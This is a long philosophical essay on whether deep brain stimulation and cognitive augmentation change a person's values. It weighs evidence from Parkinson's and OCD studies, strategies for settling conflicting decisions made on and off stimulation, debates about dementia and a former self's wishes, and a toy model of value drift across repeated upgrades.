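Kubu's team also has some evidence about values. They asked Parkinson's patients to rank their goals for surgery, including symptom goals, such as less tremor, and behavioral goals, such as going to a grandson's football games. Within three months most patients had changed the order. Changes in the ranking of symptom goals were associated with improvement, as when tremor came under control and another symptom took first place. The ranking of behavioral goals changed more subtly, and not in relation to how much the patients had improved. Kubu and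 colleagues conclude that DBS did not change what the participants valued most.

The missing correlation is only weak evidence for that conclusion. It suggests that patients were not reordering their goals in response to the benefits they had received, but if the stimulation had altered their values directly, there would be no particular reason to expect a correlation with benefit. The better evidence is that the shifts were small and that patients still wanted to work and spend time with their families, whether or not DBS had made this easier.

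In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agree that ethical claims should match the evidence, but they want to temper claims that stimulation changes personality, not dismiss them. They point out that a trial design may detect some kinds of change better than others. For example, a trial that compares group averages could miss changes in generosity if stimulation made some patients more generous and others less so.

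The 2021 review of the Parkinson's studies by Wilt and colleagues shows that, for most traits, most studies found no change or mixed results. Neither of the two other studies that measured persistence found the fall that Pham and colleagues reported, and no other study found a clear fall in self-transcendence. The only randomized trial in the review found no change in conscientiousness or neuroticism, and a mixture of decreases and no change in extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

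Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that any trait changes. They note that most samples were so small that only the strongest effects were likely to show up, and a moderate change could therefore have gone unnoticed. There was less evidence to review on goals and values. Patients generally became better able to pursue work, social life and leisure, but that doesn't show a change in what they valued. The only entry in the review's table on how important such goals were to patients shows changes in both directions.

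### What patients feared losing

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, came closer to measuring values than any of these teams. They approached 58 consecutive Parkinson's patients at the Cleveland Clinic, which avoids the bias of choosing patients with striking stories, and 49 patients and their care partners completed the study. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose characteristics connected with positive emotion, such as humor or optimism, while others chose traits like kindness, integrity or faith in God. Patients and partners then rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it.

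Average ratings from both patients and partners rose. By six months, 23 patients showed an increase of at least one standard deviation in at least one characteristic, and four showed a decrease of that size. This is a statistical cutoff that need not match what matters in a patient's life. The four losses may not be real. Judging by how closely patients' average scores at 6 and 12 months agreed, random fluctuation alone could produce about six drops of that size among 147 ratings, and Merner and colleagues found five. The 38 increases are far too many for chance to explain.

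This is good news for patients, but it only partly answers the question about values. A kindness rating measures how kind a patient is, and he might go on being kind out of habit after kindness had stopped mattering to him. Merner and colleagues also asked only about characteristics that patients might lose, so the ratings would not have recorded a newly acquired passion for charity like Mr. Garrison's.

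Hope may also have raised the scores. In earlier data from the same group, patients awaiting DBS expected to become more like they had been before the disease. Merner and colleagues doubt that the recency of the surgery or a wish to justify it had much effect, since the ratings came 6 and 12 months later. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group to test this. Kubu also co-wrote the 2021 review, so much of the reassuring evidence comes from one circle of researchers, who ask for others to replicate the 2024 study.

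*Deep Brain Stimulation: Psychological and Neuroethical Perspectives* (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025) still describes the effects of stimulation on personality and identity as less well understood than those on cognition and mood.

### Other possible causes

Even a well-measured change may have little to do with deep brain stimulation (DBS), because Parkinson's disease continues to damage the brain after the operation. In a pilot study, Kubu and colleagues asked 34 patients about the effects of both the disease and DBS. Many said the disease had changed their personality, mostly for the worse, and fewer said DBS had, mostly for the better.

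*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) covers 17 patients who had received DBS and 15 who had no electrodes but had a pump that supplied their medication. Eleven of the DBS patients and 10 of the pump patients, about two thirds of each group, reported that they had become less conscientious. Stimulation cannot explain the change in the pump patients. The disease is an obvious possible cause, though the comparison is rough. All the patients judged their earlier selves from memory, and the DBS patients had typically been on their treatment for four years, against six months for the pump patients. Thomson and colleagues, whose study is summarized in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after. They found personality changes most pronounced when the disease had progressed,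 which also points to the disease as a cause.

Changes in medication can strengthen or weaken the case that stimulation changed a patient. Pham and colleagues' patients cut their average daily dose of dopamine drugs roughly in half, from the equivalent of 1,217 mg of levodopa to 636 mg. The share who took dopamine agonists, the drugs most closely linked to compulsive gambling, fell from 92.5 to 45 percent. Pham and colleagues reason that if patients became more impulsive while taking less of these drugs, stimulation is the likelier cause. This reasoning fits the relatives' reports that patients thought less before acting, but it is less convincing for the drop in persistence, which might be apathy from the lower doses.

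DBS for OCD is usually combined with other treatment. De Haan and colleagues' hospital pairs it with cognitive behavioral therapy, and one of their patients gave part of the credit to a separate therapy for his past. A patient who spends months discussing what she wants from life may change her priorities for reasons she found in those conversations. On the process view, that would be very different from a change the electrode produced, although both would score the same on a questionnaire.

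Recovery itself may change what a patient cares about. A woman who is well enough to return to work gains colleagues, a daily routine and perhaps a sense of purpose, any of which might alter her values. Expectation can also help patients recover. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial for depression in which 3 of 15 patients improved enough to count as responders after 16 weeks of real stimulation, compared with 2 of 14 whose stimulators were secretly inactive. Another trial did find a difference between real and sham stimulation, so the current is not merely a placebo. But some of the changes patients attribute to the current may come from hope and close attention.

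### Measuring values directly

A better study would ask patients before surgery what they think is good and why, and how they would trade one good against another. Ruth could say how much pay she would give up to keep her Sundays with the children. The study would measure motivation separately, to distinguish a lost value from apathy. It would also ask patients which of their plans depend on each value, as Witt and colleagues' model requires. Because people may profess values they no longer live by, it would help to record how they spend their time and money, and to question relatives independently.

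The study would also need a comparison group. Pham and colleagues point out that this is ethically awkward, because patients similar enough to serve as controls are also candidates for the operation. Researchers could instead operate on everyone and delay switching on half of the stimulators for a few months, without telling patients or assessors which half. In Parkinson's disease, this blinding would often fail, because a patient whose tremor stops will guess that the stimulator is on. It might work better in psychiatric disorders, where improvement can be slower, and both groups could receive the same therapy during the delay.

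Recruiting enough patients may be the hardest requirement to meet. If DBS caused one patient in 50 to lose a core value, a study of 49 patients would have about a 37 percent chance of including no such patient. Researchers would need roughly 150 patients to be 95 percent sure of including one. They could then learn more by varying her stimulation, if that were safe and she agreed, and asking her the same questions at each setting without her knowing which setting was in use.

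## Who decides when the judge has been changed

Suppose such a study found a patient who ranked her work above her family with the stimulator on and reversed the order with it off. The researchers would have learned that stimulation affects what she values, but her doctors would still have to decide which ranking to act on.

Someone has to apply these criteria, and no candidate is ideal. Before the operation, the patient knows what she values but not what life with a stimulator is like. Afterwards she knows what it is like, but the stimulator may have altered the values she judges it by. It hasn't altered her relatives' brains, but they have to live with the result and may have met her only after she fell ill. De Haan and colleagues leave it to the therapist, who is responsible for the stimulator's settings, to weigh these views. But the therapist may never have known her well, and probably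 wants to believe that the treatment worked.

Some ethicists worry that depressed patients cannot give authentic consent to DBS because illness may already have altered their values. Beeker and colleagues reply that any severe illness can change what people want, and that nobody can reliably tell which changes are legitimate. They also warn that doctors who check a decision for authenticity after hearing it will tend to find fault with decisions they disagree with. Yet they make an exception for a depressed woman of 49 whose doctors told her that electroconvulsive therapy carried a 1 in 3,000 risk of death. She said she hoped to be the one. She seems to have understood the risk, but they consider her incompetent because of what she wanted. Most people would agree with them, but the case shows how hard it is to assess a patient's competence without considering what she wants.

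### How patients judge their own changes

Of the 18 people with OCD in de Haan and colleagues' study, 12 had wondered how to tell a side effect from a part of themselves. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the illness. This is a sensible method for someone who fell ill as an adult, but one man had to compare himself with the boy he remembered being in elementary school. He may have recovered that boy's curiosity, but nobody knows what sort of man the boy would have become without OCD. Another patient had hardly ever felt sexual desire and concluded that the desire that came with stimulation was alien, but the same reasoning would make good health alien to anyone who had always been ill.

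Several patients relied on people who had known them a long time. One man's sister, six years older, watched him at a few birthday parties and told him she saw the cheerful, mischievous boy again. She is a better witness than Adrian's wife, because she knew her brother before he had OCD. But she was comparing him with a distant memory, and people tend to think that a change they welcome in someone brings that person closer to their true self.

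Adrian's own method was to look for his father's habits in himself. But a son can inherit a temper that he spends his life resisting, so sharing a habit with his father doesn't show that it expresses who he is. Adrian was also more likely to notice the habits he shared with his father than the ones he didn't.

Participant 10 judged a change by how pleased she was with it. This method is least reliable when stimulation may have altered the patient's mood. De Haan and colleagues compare such patients to drunk people, who are unlikely to see their state as a problem until they sober up. Several of their patients said they had become more careless in general, and were untroubled by changes that sometimes worried their partners. The patients may have been right that there was little to worry about, or their lack of worry may have been part of the change.

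Failing to notice a change is not always a sign of bad judgment, though. Many of the same patients did not realize they were spending less time on their compulsions until a therapist or someone else pointed it out. Direct evidence that stimulation impairs decisions is mixed. Beeker and colleagues describe tests in which stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus made patients less able to stop and think about difficult choices. But this happened mainly when both options were good, so the patients lost little by hurrying.

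### Why the Dutch patient chose with the current off

The Dutch man with Parkinson's disease could be either mobile and manic or lucid and bedridden, and he chose between them while lucid. His choice had authority because he could understand and weigh his options only when he was lucid.

This reasoning does not assume that the unstimulated man was the real one. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. With the device off, she has seizures that make it hard to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should ask for her decision with the device on. Meier and D'Sa call this a threshold effect, because the device moves her across the legal line between having and lacking the capacity to decide. Because the law in England and Wales requires all practicable steps to help a person decide for herself, they argue that doctors should change the stimulator's state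 at least once before relying on a finding that a patient lacks capacity.

The Dutch doctors had to assume that the patient, being lucid, was also free enough to choose. But he could barely move, and someone in that condition may understand his options fully and still feel that he has no real choice. If Kraemer is right in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013) that authenticity was also at stake, the patient may have felt less like himself in the state that allowed him to decide.

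They also had to assume that his choice would still count once he was manic. If he had demanded a week later to leave the ward, his doctors could have held him to his decision on the grounds that he no longer had the capacity to make a new one. This resembles a Ulysses contract, but with a safeguard Ulysses lacked, because the doctors could turn the stimulation down from time to time and ask him again. He would be bedridden while he answered, but he could change his mind.

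If he had chosen the nursing home when lucid and stimulation when manic, his doctors could have followed the lucid choice, and he would have agreed with them once the stimulation was off. It would have been much worse if he had asked for stimulation when lucid and begged them to stop it when manic. Each time they stopped, he would recover his judgment and ask them to start again. His competence when lucid would still be a reason to follow that choice, but he ought to know how distressed he was when manic. His doctors could show him a recording before he chose again.

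### Two competent choices

Competence cannot settle which decision should stand when a patient is competent with her brain stimulator on and with it off. Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer whose stimulator improves her movement but lowers her mood. Surgeons offer her a choice of two operations. The simpler one would create a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. The harder one would try to remove the cancer. At the first consultation, the device is on, and she finds the risks and long recovery of the harder operation unacceptable. At the second, it is off, and she feels able to face that operation. She passes the legal test for capacity both times.

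Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to deal with such a discrepancy, which they call cross-checking strategies. They would give this patient different operations.

| Strategy | Which choice the doctors follow | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Regular state | The one she makes in her usual device state | Stoma only |
| Latest decision | The most recent one | Removal of the cancer |
| Earliest decision | The first one | Stoma only |
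| Confrontation | The one she makes after considering her reasons from the other state | Depends on her answer |
| Redesign | A new option that she accepts in both states | A third plan, if there is one |

The argument for the regular state is that she will recover and live with the stimulator on, so she is more likely to remain content with a choice she made with it on. But if her doctors found a setting next year that didn't lower her mood, she might wish she had had the cancer removed, and by then it could be too late.

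Following her latest decision gives her the most time to think, and clinics often do this already. Following her earliest would require a change in the law, because an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who still has capacity. The results of both strategies also depend on the order of her appointments. If the device had been off at her first consultation, each strategy would have produced the other's result, even though her values would have been the same.

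In the confrontation strategy, doctors record her reasons word for word while the device is on. They switch it off, wait for the effects to fade, and ask her to choose and give reasons again. After she answers, they show her what she said the first time. She might decide that her earlier answer came from gloom, or find in it a good point about the recovery that she had been too confident to consider. To be fair to both states, the doctors should then switch the device back on and show her the second set of reasons. If she still gives a different answer in each state, she has no neutral state from which to choose between them.

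Meier and D'Sa expect confrontation to give the most detailed picture, but also to take the most time. Patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two blend into what seems to be one coherent story. A clinician could try to judge which answer fits the patient's life better, but few clinicians know a patient that well. A relative might know the patient well enough, but a competent patient would have to agree to the relative being involved.

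If doctors can offer an option that the patient accepts in both states, nobody has to decide which state's choice should count. Surgeons might, for example, offer to remove the cancer without rejoining the bowel, which would spare her the risk that the join leaks. But doctors could also narrow the options until she is only agreeing to their plan.

Meier and D'Sa do not say which option is best, since that would require a theory of authenticity. They also refuse to assume that the unstimulated choice is the authentic one, because a stimulator may become part of who someone is. This patient's low mood, though, is a known side effect, so the obvious first step is to look for a setting that relieves it. If there is no such setting or no time to find one, confrontation and redesign seem better than the other three options, because they draw on her reasons in both states.

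They would offer the check to any competent patient with a stimulator, who could refuse it and still make her own decision. Offering it routinely is important because if doctors suggested switching off the device only when a patient refused the treatment they recommended, the check would become the kind of paternalism that Beeker and colleagues warn about.

### Reflecting over time

Pugh and colleagues also want patients to reflect both on and off stimulation, but to help a patient find out over time which changes she embraces as her own, whereas Meier and D'Sa's patient has to choose an operation. Pugh and colleagues can also appeal to the values she has held for years, which may help when confrontation leaves her with two answers. If the woman with cancer had long said that she would choose comfort over a longer life, then something other than her low mood supports her choice with the device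 on. If she had always wanted every possible treatment, her long-held values support her choice with the device off.

Repeated reflection can also show whether a person understands in each state what moved her in the other. Suppose the imagined woman with anorexia, whose wishes reverse when the current is switched off, can explain with it on why thinness used to matter to her, but with it off cannot see how anyone could want anything else. This would be some reason to trust her more when the current is on. It is not conclusive, because a person who has lost a fear or a prejudice may also find it hard to see what once moved her. And if the woman understands both points of view and her wishes still reverse with the current, more reflection may not help.

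### Whether former values still count

Philosophers have discussed this kind of understanding mostly in connection with dementia, where the earlier self does not come back. In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Andrew Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and delights in giving family heirlooms to her neighbors. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she tends to make a joke and change the subject. The question is whether keeping the heirlooms is still in her interest.

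Some writers side with the later self. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, so something she can no longer care about cannot make her life better or worse. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, opposes giving decisive weight to the preferences patients had when their dementia began. She points out that new preferences may come from living with dementia, an experience the earlier self never had. Carter, in *Still There*, argues against dismissing the present person as inauthentic, since life events change everyone's character and people sometimes ought to embrace the change.

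The best-known defender of the earlier self is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He held that people want their lives to be good as well as pleasant, and that what makes a life good depends partly on the person's own convictions. Someone who can no longer think about her life as a whole can't form such convictions, so he argued that others should follow the ones she had. Jongsma (2016) questions whether people with dementia undergo a "response shift", in which they adapt their values to their illness. On this view, losing an old preference is different from choosing a new one.

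A third possibility is that neither self has authority. On a purely objective theory of well-being, some things are good for Ms. Bell whatever she thinks or once thought of them. This removes the need to choose between her earlier and later judgments, but whoever draws up the list of good things then makes the decision.

Franklin-Hall gives some authority to both the former and the present self by considering values one at a time. Normally a person's present values replace her old ones because she has revised the old ones. But if she can no longer understand and appreciate a former value, she has not revised it, and it still counts towards her interests alongside what she cares about now. In the philosopher Dennis McKerlie's words, "the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall's test is whether she is answerable for the change, that is, whether it would make sense to ask her why she changed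 her mind.

His main rival is the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who thinks a patient's present outlook should govern as long as she can care about anything. Franklin-Hall objects that old values would then stop counting and later count again. At 85, Ms. Bell still cares about pleasing her neighbors, so her old wish about the heirlooms would not count. If by 88 she no longer cared about anything, it would count again. The objection is strong because it is hard to see why her interest in the heirlooms should depend on whether she still cares about her neighbors.

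Under Franklin-Hall's test, most DBS patients would have authority over their present values, since they can usually still remember and reason about their old ones. Janet can say why she used to put her friendships first, so she is answerable for her new priorities even if the stimulation produced them. Franklin-Hall thinks someone with total amnesia is likewise answerable for the values she goes on to hold, provided she can reconsider the old reasons. Pugh and colleagues are stricter, and would also ask whether something Janet valued throughout gave her a reason to change.

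The test is harder to apply to Ruth, the invented bus driver who stopped caring about her brother's children. Franklin-Hall requires emotional appreciation as well as understanding. If Ruth remembers that the children mattered but can no longer feel why, her old concern for them still counts. If she is able to feel why but no longer does, as might happen after a quarrel with her brother, her old concern does not count. The two cases look much the same from the outside, and Franklin-Hall accepts that the difference may be one of degree. Trying another setting would provide some evidence, because if her concern came back, the old setting had probably been blocking it.

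People sometimes try to settle in advance who will decide, but a directive can raise the same question again. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, discusses Mrs. Cornel, whose mother had spent 12 years in an institution with dementia. Determined to avoid the same fate, Mrs. Cornel revised her directive in January 2015 to request euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". This left the timing to a later self who might no longer be able to judge it.

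A DBS patient could write a clearer directive by stating before the operation which of Meier and D'Sa's strategies she wants her doctors to use if her choices ever differ. It would be useful, but it would not bind her while she had capacity, and it would again rely on a self who had never experienced stimulation.

### What an off switch adds

When Ms. Bell's old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests that her family imagine her as she was just before her illness and ask what she would want. This earlier Ms. Bell sees the life she has now, sympathizes with what the present Ms. Bell cares about, and knows that she is about to take that person's place. The family has to guess the answer, and her daughter has a stake in it because she might inherit the heirlooms.

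A DBS patient with the current off comes close to this imagined person. She remembers life with stimulation, and most of its mental effects have worn off, so her doctors can ask her instead of guessing. She is not exactly her earlier self, because remembering that life may have changed what she wants, but a judge with no memory of it would be worse informed.

Switching off the device tests only the effect of the stimulation. Beeker and colleagues describe a man of 63, once famously stingy, who began gambling within a month of starting DBS, ran up debts and had to sell his house. His urge to gamble stopped when doctors changed his Parkinson's medication, even though the stimulator stayed on. If the doctors had compared his choices on and off stimulation, they might have found no difference and wrongly concluded that nothing was distorting his judgment.

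Many psychiatric patients are also poorly placed to judge with the stimulator off, because their illness can return, with extreme distress or even danger. Adaptive stimulators add another difficulty because they have no single "on" state to compare. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers who worked mostly on such devices. One said that it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point", and wondered whether patients could really consent to that. Another suggested that the device could alert the patient before changing the current and let her override the change.

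Most treatments that affect the mind are harder to suspend than DBS. Some drugs take weeks to leave the body, and the effects of electroconvulsive therapy outlast the sessions. Meier and D'Sa think that even DBS effects that are reversible at first might become permanent after long stimulation. They want doctors to warn patients of this, because a patient who can no longer return to her earlier state has lost a way to check her decisions and part of her ability to withdraw consent.

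After a permanent change, doctors can still consult a record of what the patient used to value, but the record cannot include her opinion of how the change turned out. If surgeons had treated Adrian by destroying tissue, as in the older operations, he and his wife could still have compared him with their memories of how he was before, but nobody could have turned off the current for an afternoon and asked him what he thought of Adrian-2.

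## When the augmented mind outgrows the original

Adrian's wife was glad that he suffered less, whatever she thought of Adrian-2. Another OCD patient wanted to keep a change that had not relieved her illness. Damiaan Denys, one of the psychiatrists who reported on Mr B., told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whose compulsions did not ease directly after her operation. At one setting she suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave it there. He told her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned the stimulator off.

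The ethicist Maartje Schermer thinks stopping was probably justified, but finds Denys's reason inconclusive. If health means normal functioning, making a woman happier while she still has her compulsions falls outside medicine. If it means being able to achieve one's vital goals, as the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt proposes, happiness could well be one of those goals. Schermer asks instead whether the woman was better off and whether the request was really hers.

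Schermer adopts an account of well-being on which a person is well off if they are satisfied with their life as a whole, know the truth about it and judge it by their own values. A woman who knows that her compulsions disable her as much as ever, and that brain stimulation produces her good mood, would probably not be satisfied in this sense. But Schermer allows that if no other treatment worked, the woman might reasonably prefer being disabled and happy to being disabled and anxious.

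Schermer, following DeGrazia and others, holds that a new outlook is the patient's own if she approves of it, even if only afterwards, and understands how it came about. The woman's request may therefore have been autonomous, though a doctor can refuse even autonomous requests.

Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, sees a danger in relying on a person's approval after the change. Someone who wanted relief from distress might end up indifferent to things she once loved and be perfectly content, but her contentment would be part of the change being judged. If the later self's judgment always decided the matter, almost any intervention would look like a success. Fekete also rejects giving the earlier self a veto, because it would rule out changes people deliberately seek.

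Denys could have turned the current off and asked his patient again, and she would still have understood why someone might want to be happy. But a person who has become much more intelligent may have reasons that her earlier self could not understand.

### Reasons that only one self can follow

The accountant said he had been asleep during his illness. A healthy person who augments her mind cannot set aside her old values on those grounds, because her mind was working normally when she held them.

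Suppose Ruth, the bus driver, takes a treatment that makes her far better at reasoning. Afterwards she donates the money set aside for the children's schooling to research on a crop disease. She remembers exactly why the children used to come first, and she has an argument for why they no longer do, which she could not have followed before the treatment.

The argument may just be long, and the old Ruth could have checked it line by line with enough time. It may depend on ideas she could not have understood. Or the treatment may have weakened her affection for the children and also made her clever enough to justify the loss. The old Ruth would have had trouble telling a good reason she couldn't understand from a clever rationalization.

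People often trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, because they can see whether the patient recovers or the bridge stands. The original Ruth could likewise have checked whether her augmented self was better at predicting harvests. Better predictions would be a reason to trust the augmented Ruth about crops, but they would not show that crops matter more than the children.

The coherence account of Pugh and colleagues is hard to apply to augmented Ruth. It requires that some value she held throughout gave her a reason to change. She may well have such a value, since she always thought hunger was bad. When a DBS patient explains a change this way, a record of the patient's earlier values helps others check the explanation. A record of Ruth's values is less useful, because others would also have to follow her argument from the old value to the new one. Ruth can understand the change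 after augmentation, but she could not have understood it beforehand, and people with ordinary abilities still cannot.

### Growing up

Children also grow into people whose reasons they cannot yet understand. Fekete points out that a toddler cannot judge whether research or raising a family makes an adult's life worth living. Even if someone gave him the relevant information, he would lack the abilities and experience to understand it. An adult remembers wanting to live on sweets and understands why, so here too the later self understands the earlier one, but not the reverse.

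In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) traces the authority of adults to their rational capacities. Parents stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, however well she argues for it, because they expect her adult self to be better informed and to reject the choice. But he thinks this authority also depends on most children wanting to grow up. Adults who expect radical enhancement should likewise consider how their enhanced selves will see things, while those who expect no such change can ignore an imagined superior judge who finds their marriages or their love of Jane Austen worthless.

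If Agar is right, Ruth can use the comparison with childhood to decide whose judgment to heed once she has chosen the treatment, but not to decide whether to have it. An advocate of augmentation might object that he gives too much weight to what children happen to want. If an eight-year-old wanted to take a pill that would keep her eight for life, most parents would think it a mistake, and it is unclear why staying at the ordinary adult level would be different. The best reply is probably that parents have been both children and adults, so they know what she would miss, whereas nobody has yet been both an ordinary adult and a radically enhanced one. Ruth also has more to lose than a child does, because she has built much of her life around her values.

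### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices adults make without knowing what they will be like afterwards. She calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. A parent may be glad of the choice partly because having the child changed what they care about.

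The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several responses to the claim that nobody can know in advance what such an experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Sarah Moss defends the claim, and argues that people may not even be able to learn their odds from those who have had the experience. If half of all parents describe childbirth as miraculous, Moss argues, a woman knows that she has a 50 percent chance of finding it so only if she can rule out belonging to some group with different odds, and with a transformative experience it may not be obvious whether she belongs to one.

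Harman's and Kind's replies help less with radical augmentation, because the first person to take a new upgrade may have had no similar experience to build on and has no earlier users to ask. She doesn't have even uncertain odds to go on. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) calls such a step "doubly unknown", because it would transform the person and nobody has yet seen anyone go through it. A medical student has met doctors and can aspire to be like them, whereas someone who undergoes radical enhancement is more like a traveler who sets off without knowing what she is looking for.

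Other people can also still understand most of a parent's reasons. A childless friend may not know what it is like to love a daughter, but he can understand a father who says he turned down a job to be home in the evenings. Ruth's friends could not follow her argument about the crop disease. Paul's account therefore fits the uncertainty about what augmented life would feel like, but other people's inability to follow an augmented person's reasoning is a further problem.

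Transformation can also happen gradually, without one large decision. The same encyclopedia entry describes how two people smile at each other, have coffee and then dinner, and after some decades find that the relationship has changed what they want from life, though no single step was transformative. Few people regret this kind of change, but because it is gradual, it is harder to say when anyone agreed to it.

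### Ten modest upgrades

Suppose a woman has 20 values, three of which are core values, and takes ten upgrades in a row. At each upgrade, every value she still holds has a 90 percent chance of surviving, independently of the other values and of earlier upgrades. A lost value does not return. She can expect to have 18 values left after one upgrade and about seven after ten (20 × 0.9¹⁰).

| Upgrades taken | Expected share of original values left | Chance that all three core values survive |
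|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 39% |
| 5 | 59% | 21% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% |

The 90 percent figure is invented, and the result depends on every value being equally likely to survive an upgrade. If half her values were certain to survive and the other half had an 80 percent chance each time, she would still lose a tenth of them on average in the first upgrade, but after ten upgrades she could expect to keep about 55 percent instead of 35 percent. Studying the first upgrade alone would not show which outcome to expect.

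Suppose also that at every stage she is willing to become someone who shares at least 85 percent of her current values. She expects each upgrade to preserve 90 percent of them, so she approves each one. This is chained endorsement, in which each self approves of the next. Direct endorsement would require the original woman to approve of the final self. She would reject even two upgrades together, because they would leave her with 81 percent of her original values, so the ten upgrades pass the chained test but fail the direct one.

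Numerical identity is transitive. If the woman on Monday is the woman on Tuesday, and the woman on Tuesday is the woman on Wednesday, then Monday's woman is Wednesday's. Approval is not transitive, so each version of her could approve of the next while the first would reject the last. Chained endorsement therefore shows that nobody changed her against her will, but not that the final version represents the original. Direct endorsement protects what the original cared about, but it also lets her reject a life she cannot understand, much as a six-year-old might refuse to become an adult after seeing a typical working week.

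Under the core-values view, which compares the final woman directly with the original, her identity would almost always count as changed. The narrative and process views are more lenient, because she can truthfully say that she wanted to understand more, took ten upgrades and changed her mind along the way, and she could have stopped before any of them. But when she decided whether to stop, she used the values the previous upgrade had left her with.

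*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, which tells the story of Gandhi and the pills that make him slightly more murderous, proposes a compromise in which Gandhi sets a limit while he is still himself. He might give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. After the fifth pill he would want a sixth, but he would have a strong reason to stop. This suits Gandhi because he is clearly a worse person by then than when he set the limit. But an augmented person who wants to go past her limit may understand more than she did when she set it, in which case the limit would protect her old mistakes as well as her old values.

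Blackford favors reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with a pause to take stock after each. The pauses would help people notice harms that they could still recognize as harms. They would help less against gradual drift, because the people taking stock would already have drifted. Agar points out that dementia is terrible even when it comes on slowly, so a gradual change can still be one to resist. His example doesn't show that augmentation is such a change, because dementia destroys understanding, whereas augmentation would add to it.

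Some advocates of gradual enhancement would spread the steps over generations and make any large changes before birth or in infancy, so no adult would lose most of her settled values. Agar agrees that children born into a posthuman society would not face the problem he describes, though he thinks parents may reasonably prefer children who will not look down on them as primitive. The gradual approach avoids the question of whether an augmented person's values are still her own, because nobody outgrows an earlier adult self.

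### Memory, mood and reasoning

How much real enhancements might change someone's values probably depends on which ability they improve. In *The multiplicity of memory enhancement*, Fox, Fitz and Reiner (2016) argue that even "memory" is too broad a target. They distinguish working memory, which briefly holds information in mind, from memory for skills, for facts and for events in one's own life. These systems can fail separately. In one experiment they describe, people with amnesia learned a new task normally but could not recall the training session, while people with Parkinson's disease recalled the session but failed to learn the task.

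A better working memory might help Ruth compare two savings plans without changing how she remembers her past. Sharper memory for the events of her life could affect her more deeply, for instance by making her grief for her sister more vivid. When Fox and colleagues wrote, researchers still disagreed about whether drugs for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease helped healthy people.

Changes in mood may affect values more directly. Fekete suggests that someone who asks to feel less grief may come to attach less importance to the relationship she is grieving for. Feelings can also mislead people about their own reasoning. Fekete imagines a device that gives someone the thrill of understanding a difficult proof she has not understood. If such a device were possible, an augmented person's strong sense that she now understood more would not show that she did.

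In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancements, which change how a person's own mind or body functions, from tools such as a calculator, which does the sum for her. They call both "intellectual augmentation" when the aim is better thinking or decisions. The term includes proposed AI advisers that would work out what a user's stated values imply. Such an adviser might create a version of Ruth's problem without changing the user's brain, if it drew conclusions from her values by reasoning she could not follow.

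The existing devices that Erler and Müller describe are much more modest than the ten upgrades the woman receives in the thought experiment, and most of their evidence dates from about 2021 or earlier. One device is a headband that records electrical activity from the scalp and is meant to measure how well pupils are paying attention. Some Chinese schools have tried it, and critics question whether such devices measure what their makers claim. Fekete strongly favors enhancement and is chief science officer of a company that develops ways to measure brain activity, but he writes that abilities that compound from one upgrade to the next lie "far beyond what contemporary interventions can deliver".

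Evidence about values is harder to get than evidence about abilities, because a recall test can show that someone remembers more words without showing what she now cares about. Fekete cites a 2024 review of brain stimulation in children using electrodes or magnets outside the skull. He concludes there is some evidence of safety, but too little long-term evidence to judge ambitious attempts to change personality or values. His examples of changed values are thought experiments. Teng and colleagues found lasting changes in moral values after brief conversations with chatbots, but a chatbot can persuade someone without making her more intelligent. None of these sources gives a measured figure to replace the invented 90 percent.

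### Whether people would keep their values

Writers on AI and human values disagree about what people would do if they could modify themselves freely. Some expect that people would keep most of their values, because a person judges any proposed change by the values she has now. In one thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer because he does not want anyone to die. If people could choose among pills that changed their values, and understood exactly what each would do, it is hard to see why they would pick one that made them indifferent to everything they loved.

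Skeptics reply that human values look stable mainly because human powers are limited. Before reliable contraception, sex and having children largely came together, and so did the desires for them. Contraception let people have one without the other, and many now think this was faithful to what people had always valued, though people asked beforehand would have given mixed answers. The skeptics suspect that we often decide afterwards that whichever value survived was our "true" one. Greater intelligence might separate many other things that people now want together.

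Blackford questions whether people want to keep their values fixed. They train as doctors, join the army and have children, knowing that their priorities will change. Ammann adds that because people's minds are limited, they keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they have to form new values.

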